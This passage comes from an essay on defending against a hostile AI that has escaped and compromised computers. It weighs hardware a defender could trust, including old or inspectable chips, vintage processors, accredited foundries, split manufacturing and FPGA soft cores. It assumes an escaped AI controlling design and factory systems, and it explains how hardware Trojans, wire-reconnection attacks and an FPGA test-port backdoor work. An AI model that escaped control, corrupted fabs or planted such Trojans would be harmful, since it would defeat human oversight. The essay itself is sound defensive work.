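Dynamic logic charges a wire in advance and then either drains it or leaves it, which is faster than driving it both ways, but automated tools can't handle it. Another technique in the Pentium, which Shirriff also examined in *Interesting BiCMOS circuits in the Pentium, reverse-engineered* (2025), was to mix in bipolar transistors. This type can supply more current, and it cut some delays by up to 35%. IHP's more expensive process also has bipolar transistors, but their benefit fell as supply voltages dropped, so they would probably do little for a processor at 1.2 volts.

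These factors do not quite account for the 49-fold gap between Basilisk and the Pentium 4. Differences between the transistors must explain some of the rest, because "130 nm" did not mean the same thing at every company. Intel's 130 nm transistors had gates only 60 to 70 nm long. A defender using an open 130 nm kit should not expect 3 GHz.

Several hundred megahertz looks more realistic. Chinnery reports that hand-tuned chips used to be three to eight times faster than those designed with automated tools, which would put Basilisk at about 190 to 500 MHz. Chinnery and colleagues also describe a Texas Instruments chip for reading disk drives that ran at 550 MHz in a 210 nm process, an older node than Basilisk's. Its designers used automated tools and finished in nine months. They computed parts of the signal in parallel, designed a few fast registers by hand, and arranged the clock wiring so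 that the clock signal reached different registers within 60 ps of each other. However, signals flow through a chip like this in a fixed order, and a general-purpose processor is harder to speed up.

Tuning a design by hand is labor-intensive. Chinnery estimates that designers are about 16 times as productive with an automated flow as with full hand design, and the gap in results between the two methods has narrowed. Toshiba used automated tools to rebuild, at 65 nm, a processor core that other engineers had designed mostly by hand. The rebuilt core was 12.5% faster than the hand-designed version and took up 30% less area. This required a skilled team and good commercial software, but a defender who took the same approach wouldn't have to draw millions of transistors.

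Hand-tuning can also make a chip harder to inspect. Shirriff found that the standard cells in the Pentium are not exact copies of each other, because Intel adjusted the wiring inside each one to suit its neighbours. Software that compares every cell with a reference picture would flag many of them. The densest parts of the Pentium don't use standard cells at all, but they repeat the same circuit for each bit of a number, so an inspector could compare the copies. A defender who wants both speed and easy inspection would do better to add pipeline stages and improve the clock wiring than to hand-tune the cells.

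### Chips that people have read through a microscope

The 6502 powered the Apple II, and slightly altered versions powered the Atari 2600 and the Nintendo Entertainment System. Its designers drew it by hand, and nobody outside the industry had a full set of drawings. James, Silverman and Silverman recovered the circuit from photographs in their Visual6502 project, described in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (2010).

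They photographed the surface of a chip, stripped it down to the silicon, and photographed it again. After lining up the two images, they traced the outline of every wire, contact and patch of conducting silicon. A transistor forms wherever a gate wire crosses conducting silicon, so they could use the geometry of the outlines to produce a complete list of transistors and connections. They made eight errors in more than 20,000 components and caught all of them while tracing.

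The team then did the same with the Atari 2600's video chip and ran real games on a simulation of the two chips, according to Cox (2011), in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*. This is good evidence that the circuit is right, although a game would be unlikely to set off a Trojan with a rare trigger. Cox counts 3,510 transistors in the 6502, while other researchers count 4,237, about a thousand of which act only as resistors. The difference is probably due to what each of them counts as a transistor. Inspectors would need to agree on what to count before they start, since a discrepancy of about 700 transistors is more than enough to hide a Trojan.

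Shirriff examined the 600 nm Pentium with an ordinary microscope. After removing its four metal layers, Shirriff could identify inverters, NAND gates and flip-flops from the shapes underneath and work out how each one functions. The photographs are somewhat fuzzy, even with a drop of oil between the lens and the chip to sharpen the image. The upper wiring was also confusing because the third metal layer isn't flat. The fourth slopes where it crosses over, and the dark edges make the third look as if it is on top. Shirriff tells them apart by their connections or by dissolving some of the metal.

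Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon* reports that Shirriff also identified the exact transistors behind the first Pentium's division error, which cost Intel $475 million in 1994. They are in a table the chip uses for division. A microscope can therefore expose a tiny fault among 3.1 million transistors, but Shirriff already knew that this fault existed and roughly where it was. He considers the whole Pentium too large for one person to reverse engineer in depth.

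Visible light could in theory image chips with finer features than the Pentium's. Oil raises a lens's numerical aperture to about 1.4, so green light, with a wavelength of 550 nm, can in theory separate details about 196 nm apart (550/2.8). Lines 350 nm wide with equal gaps repeat every 700 nm, well above that limit. At 180 nm they repeat every 360 nm, and a good image would need nearly perfect equipment. Shirriff's pictures were already fuzzy at 600 nm, though another enthusiast reported sharper ones of a Pentium with a similar lens.

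A cautious defender would therefore draw the line at about 350 nm. The fastest chip in the table at or above that size is the Pentium MMX, at 276 VAX MIPS. A later DEC Alpha, the 21264, was faster still at 350 nm, with 15 million transistors and a clock speed of up to 600 MHz. These chips show how fast a processor can be while remaining inspectable with visible light, but they would be hard to verify because no person could trace that many transistors and Intel and DEC never published the layouts. A new open design at 350 nm would suit this kind of inspection much better.

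### Hardware made before anyone had a reason to tamper with it

An old chip's age, as well as its size, can be a reason to trust it. Nuclear disarmament researchers have developed this argument in the most detail.

An inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The two sides therefore need a device that takes the measurement and shows only "pass" or "fail". The host country must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it isn't rigged. Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes Alexander Glaser as saying that a host who builds the machine and controls the surroundings can design one that "always gives you a green light". After thirty years of research, no device had satisfied both sides.

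*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a radiation measurement device built around an Apple IIe and a 6502 processor from the early 1980s. Kütt and Glaser argue that it can be trusted because hiding a useful backdoor is extremely difficult in a machine with so little processing power. They also consider it implausible that someone forty years ago built in a flaw that could defeat a device nobody had yet designed, and that the flaw has gone unnoticed in one of the best-understood processors in the world.

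Their prototype detects 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 ranges of energy. It then compares the counts with a template from a genuine item:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in range i and Tᵢ is the count in the template. A large total means the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the totals for the two groups were clearly distinct. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. Kütt and Glaser tested no weapons material, but they showed that a 1 MHz processor is fast enough to tell these sources apart.

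The second reason also applies well to a hostile AI, because a chip made in 1985, or even 2005, can't contain a Trojan that such an AI designed. A defender who relies on a chip's age doesn't need to see its transistors, so they can use a Pentium 4 even though its features are too small to see with visible light. A Pentium 4 is about 15 times as fast as a Pentium MMX, and people could immediately start using the ones they have in storage.

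The owner has to verify that the chip is old. Manufacturers still make 6502s, and total production may have reached ten billion, so it would not be hard to print an old date on a new one and pass it off as old. Kütt and Glaser leave this check for later work and suggest either X-raying the chip to compare it with the known circuit or proving where it came from. A chip from a sealed box in a museum's storeroom has a better-documented origin than one bought at an online auction.

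Other parts of the computer can be newer than its processor. Kütt and Glaser had to add two modern circuit cards, one with a ready-made high-voltage module, and they would like to use punched cards instead of memory chips to store the program. In personal computers, the start-up program moved during the 1990s from chips that were hard to alter to flash memory that software can rewrite. A Pentium 4 machine that has been online since an AI escaped could have a corrupted start-up program even if its processor is clean. From about 2008, most Intel computers also had a separate management processor with its own software, where an intruder could hide code.

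Old processors can also contain accidental design errors, which an AI could find and write programs to exploit. The 6502 has few places for such errors, but a Pentium 4 has thousands of times more transistors. Old computers also wear out and nobody makes more of them, so they are best for the first urgent jobs, including the design and inspection of new chips.

### How much old capacity exists

Factories still make large numbers of chips at 130 nm and above, mostly to control power, read sensors or run simple functions in cars and appliances. Much of this work uses 200 mm wafers, while the most advanced factories use 300 mm wafers. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, forecast in 2023 that capacity at 200 mm factories would exceed 7.7 million wafers a month by 2026. Only part of that capacity could be used for processors, because many of the production lines make power components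 or sensors and could not switch quickly.

A defender would need only a small fraction of the forecast capacity. A 200 mm wafer has an area of about 31,400 mm², enough for roughly 800 chips of Basilisk's size after losses at the edges. A thousand wafers a month, about one eight-thousandth of the forecast capacity, would therefore yield roughly 800,000 chips before defects. The supply of old-node silicon is unlikely to limit production as long as some factories keep running.

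If a chip factory stops, restarting it takes weeks or months. A winter storm cut the power to Samsung's factory in Austin in February 2021, and production took about six weeks to return to nearly normal. After a fire the following month, Renesas needed about four weeks to resume production at its Naka factory in Japan and about three months to restore full capacity. Both companies had working suppliers, trained staff and functioning computers. Wafers started after that still need their normal processing time, which was 12 weeks for the first wafer.space run.

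Building a new fab takes much longer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020 averaged just under two years from the start of construction to readiness for production. An old-node line could reuse an existing building and second-hand machines, but the staff would still have to tune hundreds of process steps until the chips worked.

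### Small factories and home-made chips

A defender could also avoid large factories. Minimal Fab, a system from Japan's national research institute AIST, processes wafers 12.5 mm across in a row of machines each about 30 cm wide. The wafers travel in sealed carriers, so the building needs no clean room. Google's *Open source PDKs joining the Linux Foundation's CHIPS Alliance* (2023) lists Minimal Fab among the organisations that have released open process design kits. Minimal Fab's users have made mostly sensors and simple circuits. A 6502 at its original size measures 3.9 by 4.3 mm, so a wafer would hold about four.

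LibreSilicon, which *Trustless TEE* lists with Minimal Fab as an open kit, goes further and publishes a recipe for the 1 µm manufacturing process itself. Any suitably equipped clean room could in principle follow it. The project has produced test structures but no processor. Tokai Rika, a Japanese maker of car parts with its own chip line, also offers an open 1 µm kit, mainly for small student and hobby designs. Intel made the 386 at 1 µm, so the node itself would allow a 32-bit processor, but it is unclear whether these lines could make a chip with the 386's 285,000 transistors without a fatal defect.

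A university with a well-equipped clean room should be able to make a simple silicon processor. In 2019 a team led from MIT built a 16-bit processor based on RISC-V using carbon nanotube transistors, a much less mature technology than silicon. It had more than 14,000 transistors, over three times as many as the 6502.

Individuals have managed less. *Turtles All the Way Down* reported in 2014 that Jeri Ellsworth had spent two years building a chip factory at home and had apparently made only single transistors. It predicted that home-made chips would remain out of reach for a considerable time. In 2018 Sam Zeloof, a high-school student in New Jersey, made a chip with six transistors in a garage, and in 2021 he made one with 100. A 6502 needs about 40 times as many, all of them working, and would still be roughly 700 times slower than the 386.

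### Running a factory without trusted computers

In August 2018 TSMC, the world's largest foundry, installed software on a new machine without first scanning it for viruses. When staff connected the machine to the factory network, a variant of the WannaCry worm spread to production equipment that ran an unpatched version of Windows. The worm was more than a year old, and nobody had aimed it at TSMC. Several factories stopped, and recovery took about three days. TSMC first estimated the cost at about 3% of that quarter's revenue.

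A hostile AI with access to such a network could do far worse. Computers set each machine's recipe, track every wafer, and control the gases, ultrapure water and air. An attacker could ruin months of production by setting temperatures slightly wrong, or damage machines that take a year to replace.

Planting a Trojan through these computers would be harder. A recipe for heating or coating applies to the whole wafer, so changing it can make every transistor slightly worse but can't rewire a single gate. The masks define the circuit pattern. At old nodes, the pattern on a mask is usually four or five times larger than the one it prints, so the mask lines for a 350 nm process are at least 1.4 µm wide. An inspector can easily check them with visible light and then lock the masks away.

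Minimal Fab's method is weaker in this respect. A computer-controlled projector puts the pattern directly onto the wafer, so there is no mask to check, and a corrupted controller could alter a single chip. The owner would have to inspect every chip or control the projector with a computer that has already passed inspection.

Defenders who inspect the finished chips thoroughly need the factory to keep working, but they don't have to trust its computers. The staff could disconnect every machine from the network, reinstall its software from discs that predate the incident, and enter recipes by hand from paper. They could check the thickness of each layer with independent gauges. Factories in the 1970s largely worked this way, with operators moving wafers between furnaces, so an older line with manual handling is a better candidate than a highly automated one. No chipmaker is known to have tried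 this on a modern line, and losing the vendors' remote support might be as troublesome as losing the network.

Small chips can be designed without a computer. The 6502's engineers spent months checking the layout with a ruler, then cut the mask pattern out of plastic film the size of a large table. One version of the chip had a faulty instruction but still sold in huge numbers. Larger chips do need computers, though not modern ones. Intel simulated the 386's logic on an IBM mainframe much slower than a 100 MHz Pentium, and arranged its standard cells with a program written by a Berkeley graduate student. Basilisk should be powerful enough to help design a chip the size of the 386.

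## Trusted foundries and split manufacturing

Instead of inspecting every chip, a buyer can vet the factory and trust what it makes. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has bought some of its chips this way for more than twenty years. Its program shows what vetting costs and how easily the arrangement can fail. In split manufacturing, an untrusted factory makes the transistors, and a vetted one adds the wiring that connects them into a particular circuit.

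### What accreditation checks

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits companies for separate steps in chip production, such as design, mask making, wafer manufacture, packaging and testing. In certain military systems, any chip designed or made for a specific military purpose must come from an accredited supplier, according to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*. DMEA defines trust as confidence gained by assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip.

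The requirements fit that definition. NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a presentation at a defence industry conference, lists security clearances for staff and premises, process controls, internal and external audits, and a documented chain of custody showing who held the chips at each stage. None of these requires inspecting the inside of a finished chip.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on IBM

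The US government had earlier tried owning a chip plant. In 1990 the National Security Agency (NSA) launched a chip laboratory, which National Semiconductor ran for it (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). But a leading factory costs billions of dollars, and the Pentagon buys too few chips to keep one busy. In 2004 the Pentagon and the NSA began buying from IBM instead.

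The program later admitted other companies, and by August 2014 it had 64 accredited suppliers. Besides IBM, 15 of them could manufacture chips, but none of those 15 offered the advanced technology the Pentagon needed, which then generally meant 90 nm or smaller. Two months later, IBM announced that it would hand its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company whose main investor was the government of Abu Dhabi. IBM was keen to leave the business and paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it.

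The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had studied the program that year. Marie Mak, a GAO director, told Congress that the Pentagon had planned for malicious circuits and leaked secrets, but not for losing its only advanced supplier. The GAO reported in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015) that nothing could replace IBM's service in the near term. An advisory board had called for urgent action ten years earlier.

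GlobalFoundries took over the contract, but in 2018 it stopped developing nodes below 12 nm. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a new ten-year contract with the company, with a ceiling of $3.1 billion and a first order of $17.3 million (GlobalFoundries, 2023).

### Which plants hold accreditation

The table lists some of the accredited plants, with the approximate smallest node each one is known for.

| Plant | Operator | Smallest node |
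|---|---|---|
| Malta, New York | GlobalFoundries | 12 nm |
| East Fishkill, New York | onsemi | 45 nm |
| Burlington, Vermont | GlobalFoundries | 90 nm |
| Bloomington, Minnesota | SkyWater | 90 nm |
| Albuquerque, New Mexico | Sandia National Laboratories | 350 nm |

GlobalFoundries sold the former IBM plant in East Fishkill to onsemi, which announced its accreditation in October 2024. Malta's accreditation, reported in Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023), extended the program to 12 nm.

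The older plants are the most useful to a defender because a buyer can both vet their staff and inspect their chips, using infrared light or, at 350 nm, an ordinary microscope.

In January 2026 IonQ, an American quantum computing company, agreed to buy SkyWater for $1.8 billion. The Federal Trade Commission cleared the purchase on 31 July. Godoy (2026), in *FTC approves IonQ acquisition of SkyWater semiconductor foundry*, reports that the commission's chairman had wanted IonQ to guarantee rival quantum companies fair access to the factory, but the agency's leaders could not agree on conditions and imposed none. SkyWater became an IonQ subsidiary and kept its chief executive, according to Petersen (2026), in *IonQ Acquires SkyWater Technology*.

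It is not clear whether DMEA has reviewed SkyWater's accreditation since the sale. A change of owner may not interrupt it for long. The Minnesota plant first qualified in 2010, under an earlier owner, and had to qualify again when SkyWater took it over in 2017. SkyWater said that requalifying took less than two weeks. IonQ also does not raise the question of foreign ownership that GlobalFoundries did. For anyone relying on SKY130, a more practical worry is whether IonQ will keep selling factory time to small outside customers.

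### Looking for tampering in factory records

The Pentagon also wanted chips from advanced factories whose operators would never reorganise them around security clearances. In 2020 it began developing "quantifiable assurance", in which officials buy from an ordinary factory and search its production data for signs of tampering. An unexplained delay, or a batch of wafers that went through different steps from neighbouring batches, might mean that somebody had interfered.

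The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the Pentagon missed a legal deadline of January 2021 for setting the necessary standards. The NSA declined to help lead the work because it could not expand its capacity in time.

In a trial that followed, BAE Systems and Raytheon designed three chips, and Intel and GlobalFoundries made them while collecting the data the Pentagon had asked for. The factories already recorded nearly all of it, but each company supplied it in a different form, and licences restricted who could see some of it. The trial also exposed vulnerabilities and gaps in the design data that nobody had noticed.

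In *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), a panel of 27 experts reviewed the quantifiable assurance method. They judged it promising but objected to its name, because assurance can't be measured. They said the trusted foundry system relies on trusting people and the new method on trusting data, and they recommended using both. Estimates of the cost of adding protection for classified work to a commercial factory ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel found none credible without further analysis.

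The Pentagon has since adopted the term "evidence-based assurance". Its *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) allows this approach as an alternative to using accredited suppliers, although custom chips must still come from those suppliers when they are available. In August 2026 the NSA published a catalogue of threats to custom chips and a first set of countermeasures. The chip company Rambus notes that the guidance calls for extra checks unless accredited suppliers do all the work on a chip.

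The government is also paying to have advanced chips made in the United States. Congress provided $39 billion for factories in 2022, and both Intel and TSMC now make advanced chips in Arizona. Intel received a further $3 billion in 2024 for Secure Enclave, a program to supply the Pentagon with chips more advanced than GlobalFoundries can make. But in August 2026 the GAO reported that the Commerce Department had cancelled or paused awards under its advanced packaging program.

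### Programs in other countries

European authorities audit the sites that design and make chips for passports and bank cards, under an international scheme called Common Criteria. Independent laboratories also attack samples of the chips, so the scheme tests the product as well as its maker. But the laboratories look mainly for weaknesses that a thief could exploit and don't compare every cell with the layout.

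India's government owns a 180 nm factory at Mohali that makes processors for the country's space program. China publishes a list of processors that have passed a state security evaluation, most of them from domestic designers. Both governments are trying to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, but this independence would not help if an AI had broken into their own design computers.

### Vetted people and unvetted software

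Accreditation would make some attacks by an AI harder. An AI might need a person to swap a mask or carry a storage drive into the plant, and people with security clearances are probably harder to recruit. A good chain of custody also makes it harder to replace a few chips after manufacture, which is the kind of attack destructive sampling is least likely to catch.

But a cleared engineer uses the same commercial design software as everyone else, and the plant buys its machines and their updates from ordinary suppliers. Coleman's panel acknowledged that the trusted foundry system "assumes but does not verify" that normal commercial practice keeps chips free of tampering. The infected machine at TSMC in 2018 came from a supplier, so security clearances for TSMC's staff would not have prevented the infection.

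Data-based checks might do even worse against an AI, because the evidence comes from the factory's own computers. An intruder who controlled them could tamper with a chip and leave perfect records. The panel thought the method would add little at old plants without automation, which are run mostly by people and produce little data. Being run mostly by people is another advantage of old plants against a hostile AI.

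The panel also questioned past spending, which had concentrated on the factory. It rated mask making and wafer manufacture as the steps least vulnerable to tampering, because an adversary would find it extremely hard to alter them unnoticed. Design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration carried the most risk. The panel had advanced factories in mind and did not consider an AI that controls the factories' computers. Its ranking probably still applies, since editing a design file is much easier than changing a circuit on a wafer. A defender with limited staff should therefore check the netlist and layout before worrying about the factory's security clearances.

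Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* lists 18 categories of threat in the NSA's new catalogue, including threats to design software and computer networks. The recommended measures include protected design environments and limits on who may change a file. These are sensible, but a computer has to enforce them, and the limits offer little protection if an AI already controls that computer.

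Classified design work may offer better protection because it takes place on separate networks, which an AI might not have reached. Isolated networks can still be infected, though. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive.

### Dividing a chip between two factories

A chip's transistors and lowest wires have the smallest features. The upper wires are thicker and farther apart, so an older factory can print them. Split manufacturing uses this difference.

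The designer lays out the complete chip and splits the layout file at a chosen metal layer. An advanced but untrusted factory receives the lower part, makes the transistors and the first layers of wiring, and ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted factory. The trusted factory aligns its own masks with marks on the wafers, adds the remaining wiring, and tests the chips. The advanced factory never receives the upper part of the file, so it sees the cells without many of the connections between them.

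Cutting above the first metal layer hides the most wiring from the advanced factory, but the trusted factory then has to print wires almost as fine as the advanced factory's. Cutting higher up lets an older factory finish the chip but reveals more of the circuit. Both factories must also handle wafers of the same size. Advanced factories use 300 mm wafers, which many older ones can't process, although the one in East Fishkill can.

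IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began funding work on split manufacturing in 2011. In 2013, a team at Cornell University reported a working FPGA made in two foundries. The method is therefore physically possible, but it has remained mostly a research subject.

### Working out the missing wires

If a cut separates n outputs from the n inputs they drive, there are n! ways to reconnect them, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for only 20 wires. This number overstates the protection because the real connections are far from random. Layout software puts connected cells close together to keep the wires short, and the lower layers often contain a stub of wire that points towards its destination.

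In 2013 Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri tried joining each loose end to a nearby partner and recovered 96% of the missing connections in a set of small test circuits. Wang and colleagues improved the attack in 2016 by matching all the wires at once. Their program looks for the set of connections with the smallest total cost:

Σ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if the attacker joins output i to input j and 0 if not, and the penalty cᵢⱼ rises with the distance between them. Every input must have exactly one driver, and no output may drive more inputs than its transistors can supply. The program also rejects connections that create a loop in the logic or make a signal arrive too late. By 2019, a neural network could guess the connections about a fifth more accurately, and in less than a hundredth of the time, when the cut was above the first metal layer.

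Large chips are harder to reconstruct. Magaña, Shi and Davoodi tested designs with millions of connections in 2016, and choosing the nearest partner for each wire was seldom right more than 5% of the time. A better version of the attack gave a fairly short list of candidates for each wire, which often included the right one. Someone trying to copy the chip would need to get nearly every wire right, but an attacker planting a Trojan might need to find only the flip-flop that records a program's privileges.

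### Hiding the wires better

Designers can mislead the attacker by moving connected cells apart, swapping connections, or blocking the shortest wiring routes. Each method lengthens some wires, which tends to slow the chip.

Imeson, Emtenan, Garg and Tripunitara proposed a stronger defence in 2013. They assumed that the attacker already has the full netlist, as anyone would with a published design, and wants to find one particular cell on the wafer. The designer moves wires into the hidden layers until every cell looks the same as at least k − 1 others. The attacker's best guess then has at most a 1/k chance of being right, or 2% if k is 50. Altering all 50 candidates would require about 50 times as many changes, which an inspector would be more likely to notice. However, a high k requires moving a large share of the wires, which makes the chip bigger and slower.

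This defence depends on keeping the upper layers secret, and an AI that had been on the design computer would have the whole layout. The defender would need to produce the layout on an offline machine, using dice for the random choices, and release only the lower part. Once the unfinished wafers had arrived, the defender could publish the rest for others to check. The advanced factory could still sabotage the chip without knowing the wiring, for example by weakening every transistor or tampering with a memory block, which is easy to recognise from its regular pattern.

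The handover does give inspectors an unusual chance to examine the wafer. If the cut is above the first metal layer, that layer arrives close to the surface, so inspectors can photograph it with an electron microscope without grinding anything away. Factories already use such microscopes on wafers in production. Most types of cell have different shapes in this layer, so inspectors could compare the shapes with the layout before the trusted factory covers them. However, electron microscopes are too slow to cover whole wafers in this detail, so inspectors could examine only a few chips or the most sensitive parts of each one.

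After an AI compromise, split manufacturing would require both a working advanced factory, the kind that depends most on computers, and a trusted plant with matching equipment. It would be much easier to arrange for an old plant to make the whole chip. Governments would get more from split manufacturing by using it beforehand to stockpile faster chips.

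## Computers built on field-programmable gate arrays

Split manufacturing hides some of a chip's wires from the factory that makes its transistors. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) hides far more, because the factory makes a generic chip that the owner later configures as a processor. A defender who already has FPGAs can therefore have a new processor within hours of finishing its design, instead of waiting months for a shuttle run.

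### How code becomes a circuit

An FPGA is a grid of small, identical logic blocks with a mesh of wires between them. The main part of each block is a lookup table (LUT), a tiny memory that stores the output for every combination of its inputs. A four-input table stores 2⁴ = 16 bits, one for each combination. If the owner fills the table with 0110 repeated four times, it outputs 1 whenever its first two inputs differ. Any other function of four inputs needs only a different set of 16 bits. Each block also has a flip-flop, which can keep the table's output until the next clock tick.

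Electronic switches connect the blocks. Midstall's *Aegis*, an open FPGA design from 2026, has 18 configuration bits for each logic block, including the 16 in its table. Another 28 bits set the switches around the block, so most of the bits describe wiring. Larger FPGAs also have ready-made blocks for memory, multiplication and fast connections.

The bitstream is the file with all these settings. Most FPGAs lose their settings when the power goes off, so a separate flash chip stores the bitstream and the FPGA loads it at every start.

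Engineers call a processor made this way a soft core. Its RTL can be the same as for an ordinary chip, but Yosys translates it into lookup tables instead of standard cells. Another program, such as nextpnr, picks a block for each table and a path for each wire, and a third writes these choices into a bitstream. To fix a mistake, an engineer only has to correct the RTL and run the software again. A soft core is slower than a purpose-built chip because every signal has to pass through switches that the chip doesn't need.

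### What the foundry cannot know

A factory planting a Trojan like the one in *A2* has to find the flip-flop that records a program's privileges, which it can do from the layout of an ordinary processor. Somlo (2019), in *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer*, argues that an FPGA's maker can't do this, because it doesn't know what the buyer will build or where each part will go. By this argument, the worst the maker can plant is a fault that stops the computer, rather than one that secretly compromises it while it appears to work.

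Owners can also vary the placement themselves by giving the placement software a different random starting number, which produces a different arrangement of the same circuit. In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* Huang compares this to a common software defence that loads a program's parts at unpredictable memory addresses. He considers it easy and useful but says it doesn't give complete protection.

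Suppose an attacker has sabotaged m of an FPGA's N flip-flops, and the processor has s flip-flops worth attacking. If every position is equally likely, the chance that at least one of them lands on a sabotaged position is about

1 − (1 − m/N)ˢ

The largest version of Lattice's ECP5 has 84,000 LUTs, according to CNX Software's *Radiona ULX3S Open Source Hardware ECP5 FPGA Development Board Launched for $99* (2020), and about as many flip-flops. If a design has two sensitive flip-flops placed at random, an attacker who has sabotaged 100 of the chip's flip-flops has about a 0.24% chance of hitting at least one sensitive one. For an even chance, the attacker would have to sabotage about 24,600. Placement software prefers some positions, such as those near the memory blocks, so a well-informed attacker would do somewhat better.

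Huang expects an attack on that scale to enlarge the chip enough to show on an X-ray. Bulky additions would, but thousands of triggers as small as the one in *A2* might fit into existing gaps. Some of these triggers, though, would be next to wires that are busy in normal use and would go off by accident. The computer would probably crash at random, and its owner would stop using it.

The owner should roll dice to pick the random number after the chip has arrived. If everyone downloads the same bitstream, a factory can load it too, find the sensitive flip-flop and sabotage the next batch. Publishing the number later doesn't endanger chips that already exist, and it lets other groups rebuild the bitstream and compare hashes.

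Somlo's other argument is that a regular grid is easier to inspect. Makers of commercial FPGAs don't publish their layouts, but an inspector can look for a block that differs from the thousands of others. If an attacker altered the master copy of the block, though, every block will match. The inspector would then have to trace the circuit of one block, which might be about as much work as tracing the 6502. The ECP5 is a 40 nm chip, and Xilinx's 7-series, another popular family, is at 28 nm. At those nodes, this inspection requires an electron microscope and destroys the sample.

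### The parts that stay in one place

Random placement doesn't protect an FPGA's fixed circuits, such as its memory blocks, external connections and the engine that loads the bitstream. A Trojan in the underlying chip might need fewer than 100 gates, according to *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020).

In a Hacker News thread about Somlo's computer, *A trustworthy, free (libre), Linux capable, self-hosting 64bit RISC-V computer*, one reader suggested that an FPGA could contain a hidden processor that reads and rewrites the configuration. Another answered that the processor could not tell which blocks made up which part of the soft core, since every layout is different. The first replied that connections between neighbouring gates would still look similar, so a program could search for the pattern. A third objected that the hidden processor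 would need a link to nearly every wire, which would be expensive and easy to detect.

The third objection does not account for wiring that the chip already has. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2021) describes an internal port on Xilinx's 7-series that can read back the configuration. A hidden processor could use that port with few new wires, but it would also need enough memory to hold and search a map of the circuit. Huang could see memory blocks in infrared pictures of a 22 nm chip, so an extra one should be visible in an FPGA whose package exposes the back of the silicon. Some FPGAs openly include a fixed ARM processor with closed start-up code, and a defender should avoid those.

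The best-known report of an actual FPGA backdoor concerns the ProASIC3, a chip with military customers. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012), Skorobogatov and Woods describe undocumented commands on its JTAG port, which is used for testing and programming. They extracted the secret key to these commands by measuring faint signals that the chip gave off as it worked. Anyone with the key could read out the owner's design, reprogram the chip or permanently damage it.

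The manufacturer, Microsemi, disputed this. In a statement quoted in eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said that it disables the internal test facility in every chip it ships, and that only a customer's own passcode can open the facility. It also said it could not confirm or deny the findings, according to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*. Skorobogatov later wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had confirmed the feature was its factory test interface. He also rejected press reports that Chinese manufacturers had planted it.

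Errata Security (2012) called both sides dishonest and suspected that the researchers had only broken into the next of several ordinary security levels. But the researchers did read back a configuration that Microsemi had assured customers nobody could read. A poorly protected test interface seems more likely than sabotage. A defender has to worry about both, because an AI could find and use an accidental opening as easily as a deliberate one. Using this opening requires access to the JTAG port, so the owner can guard against it by leaving the port unconnected, or by cutting the tracks to it once the chip holds its final design.

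### Precursor

Huang applied the argument for FPGAs in Precursor, a handheld computer. Its main chip, a Xilinx Spartan-7, runs a 32-bit RISC-V core at 100 MHz. CNX Software's *Precursor is a mobile, open hardware, dual FPGA development kit (Crowdfunding)* lists 4-kilobyte caches and a memory management unit. A second FPGA, a Lattice iCE40 running at 18 MHz, controls power and charging. It also sits between the main processor and parts the designers don't trust, such as the Wi-Fi module.

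The manufacturer Sutajio Kosagi's sales page, *Precursor*, lists the device at $590, with 16 megabytes of working memory and 128 megabytes of storage. Huang's team wrote an operating system for it, Xous. The main application stores passwords, produces login codes, and can type a password into another computer by acting as a USB keyboard. The device can also generate its own secret keys and write them into its bitstream, according to Crowd Supply's *Xous 0.9 Release, Secured Boot, EMC Testing Redux*.

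Precursor has far too little memory for a modern web browser, and it has no mobile modem, though an owner can attach one. Its maker says its computing power falls between that of a 2002 Palm m515 and a 2003 Palm Treo 600. According to a discussion on Hackaday, the FPGA is about 80% full despite holding only a single small core, because four circuits for speeding up encryption take up most of the space. A defender who wanted a general-purpose computer could leave these out and use the room for something else. As it stands, Precursor suits jobs such as guarding keys and confirming messages, but it couldn't be used to design a chip.

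Its keyboard and screen are also easy to inspect, so a user can check the whole path from the keys to the processor. However, the supply is small. The crowdfunding campaign raised $514,821, enough for about a thousand devices at the campaign price of $512.

### Closed tools and a broken seal

Huang chose the Spartan-7 over the ECP5 because it uses a quarter to half as much power, which lets the battery last all day. But the Spartan-7 needed Xilinx's closed compiler, while the ECP5 already had open tools. A tampered compiler could insert a backdoor into the bitstream.

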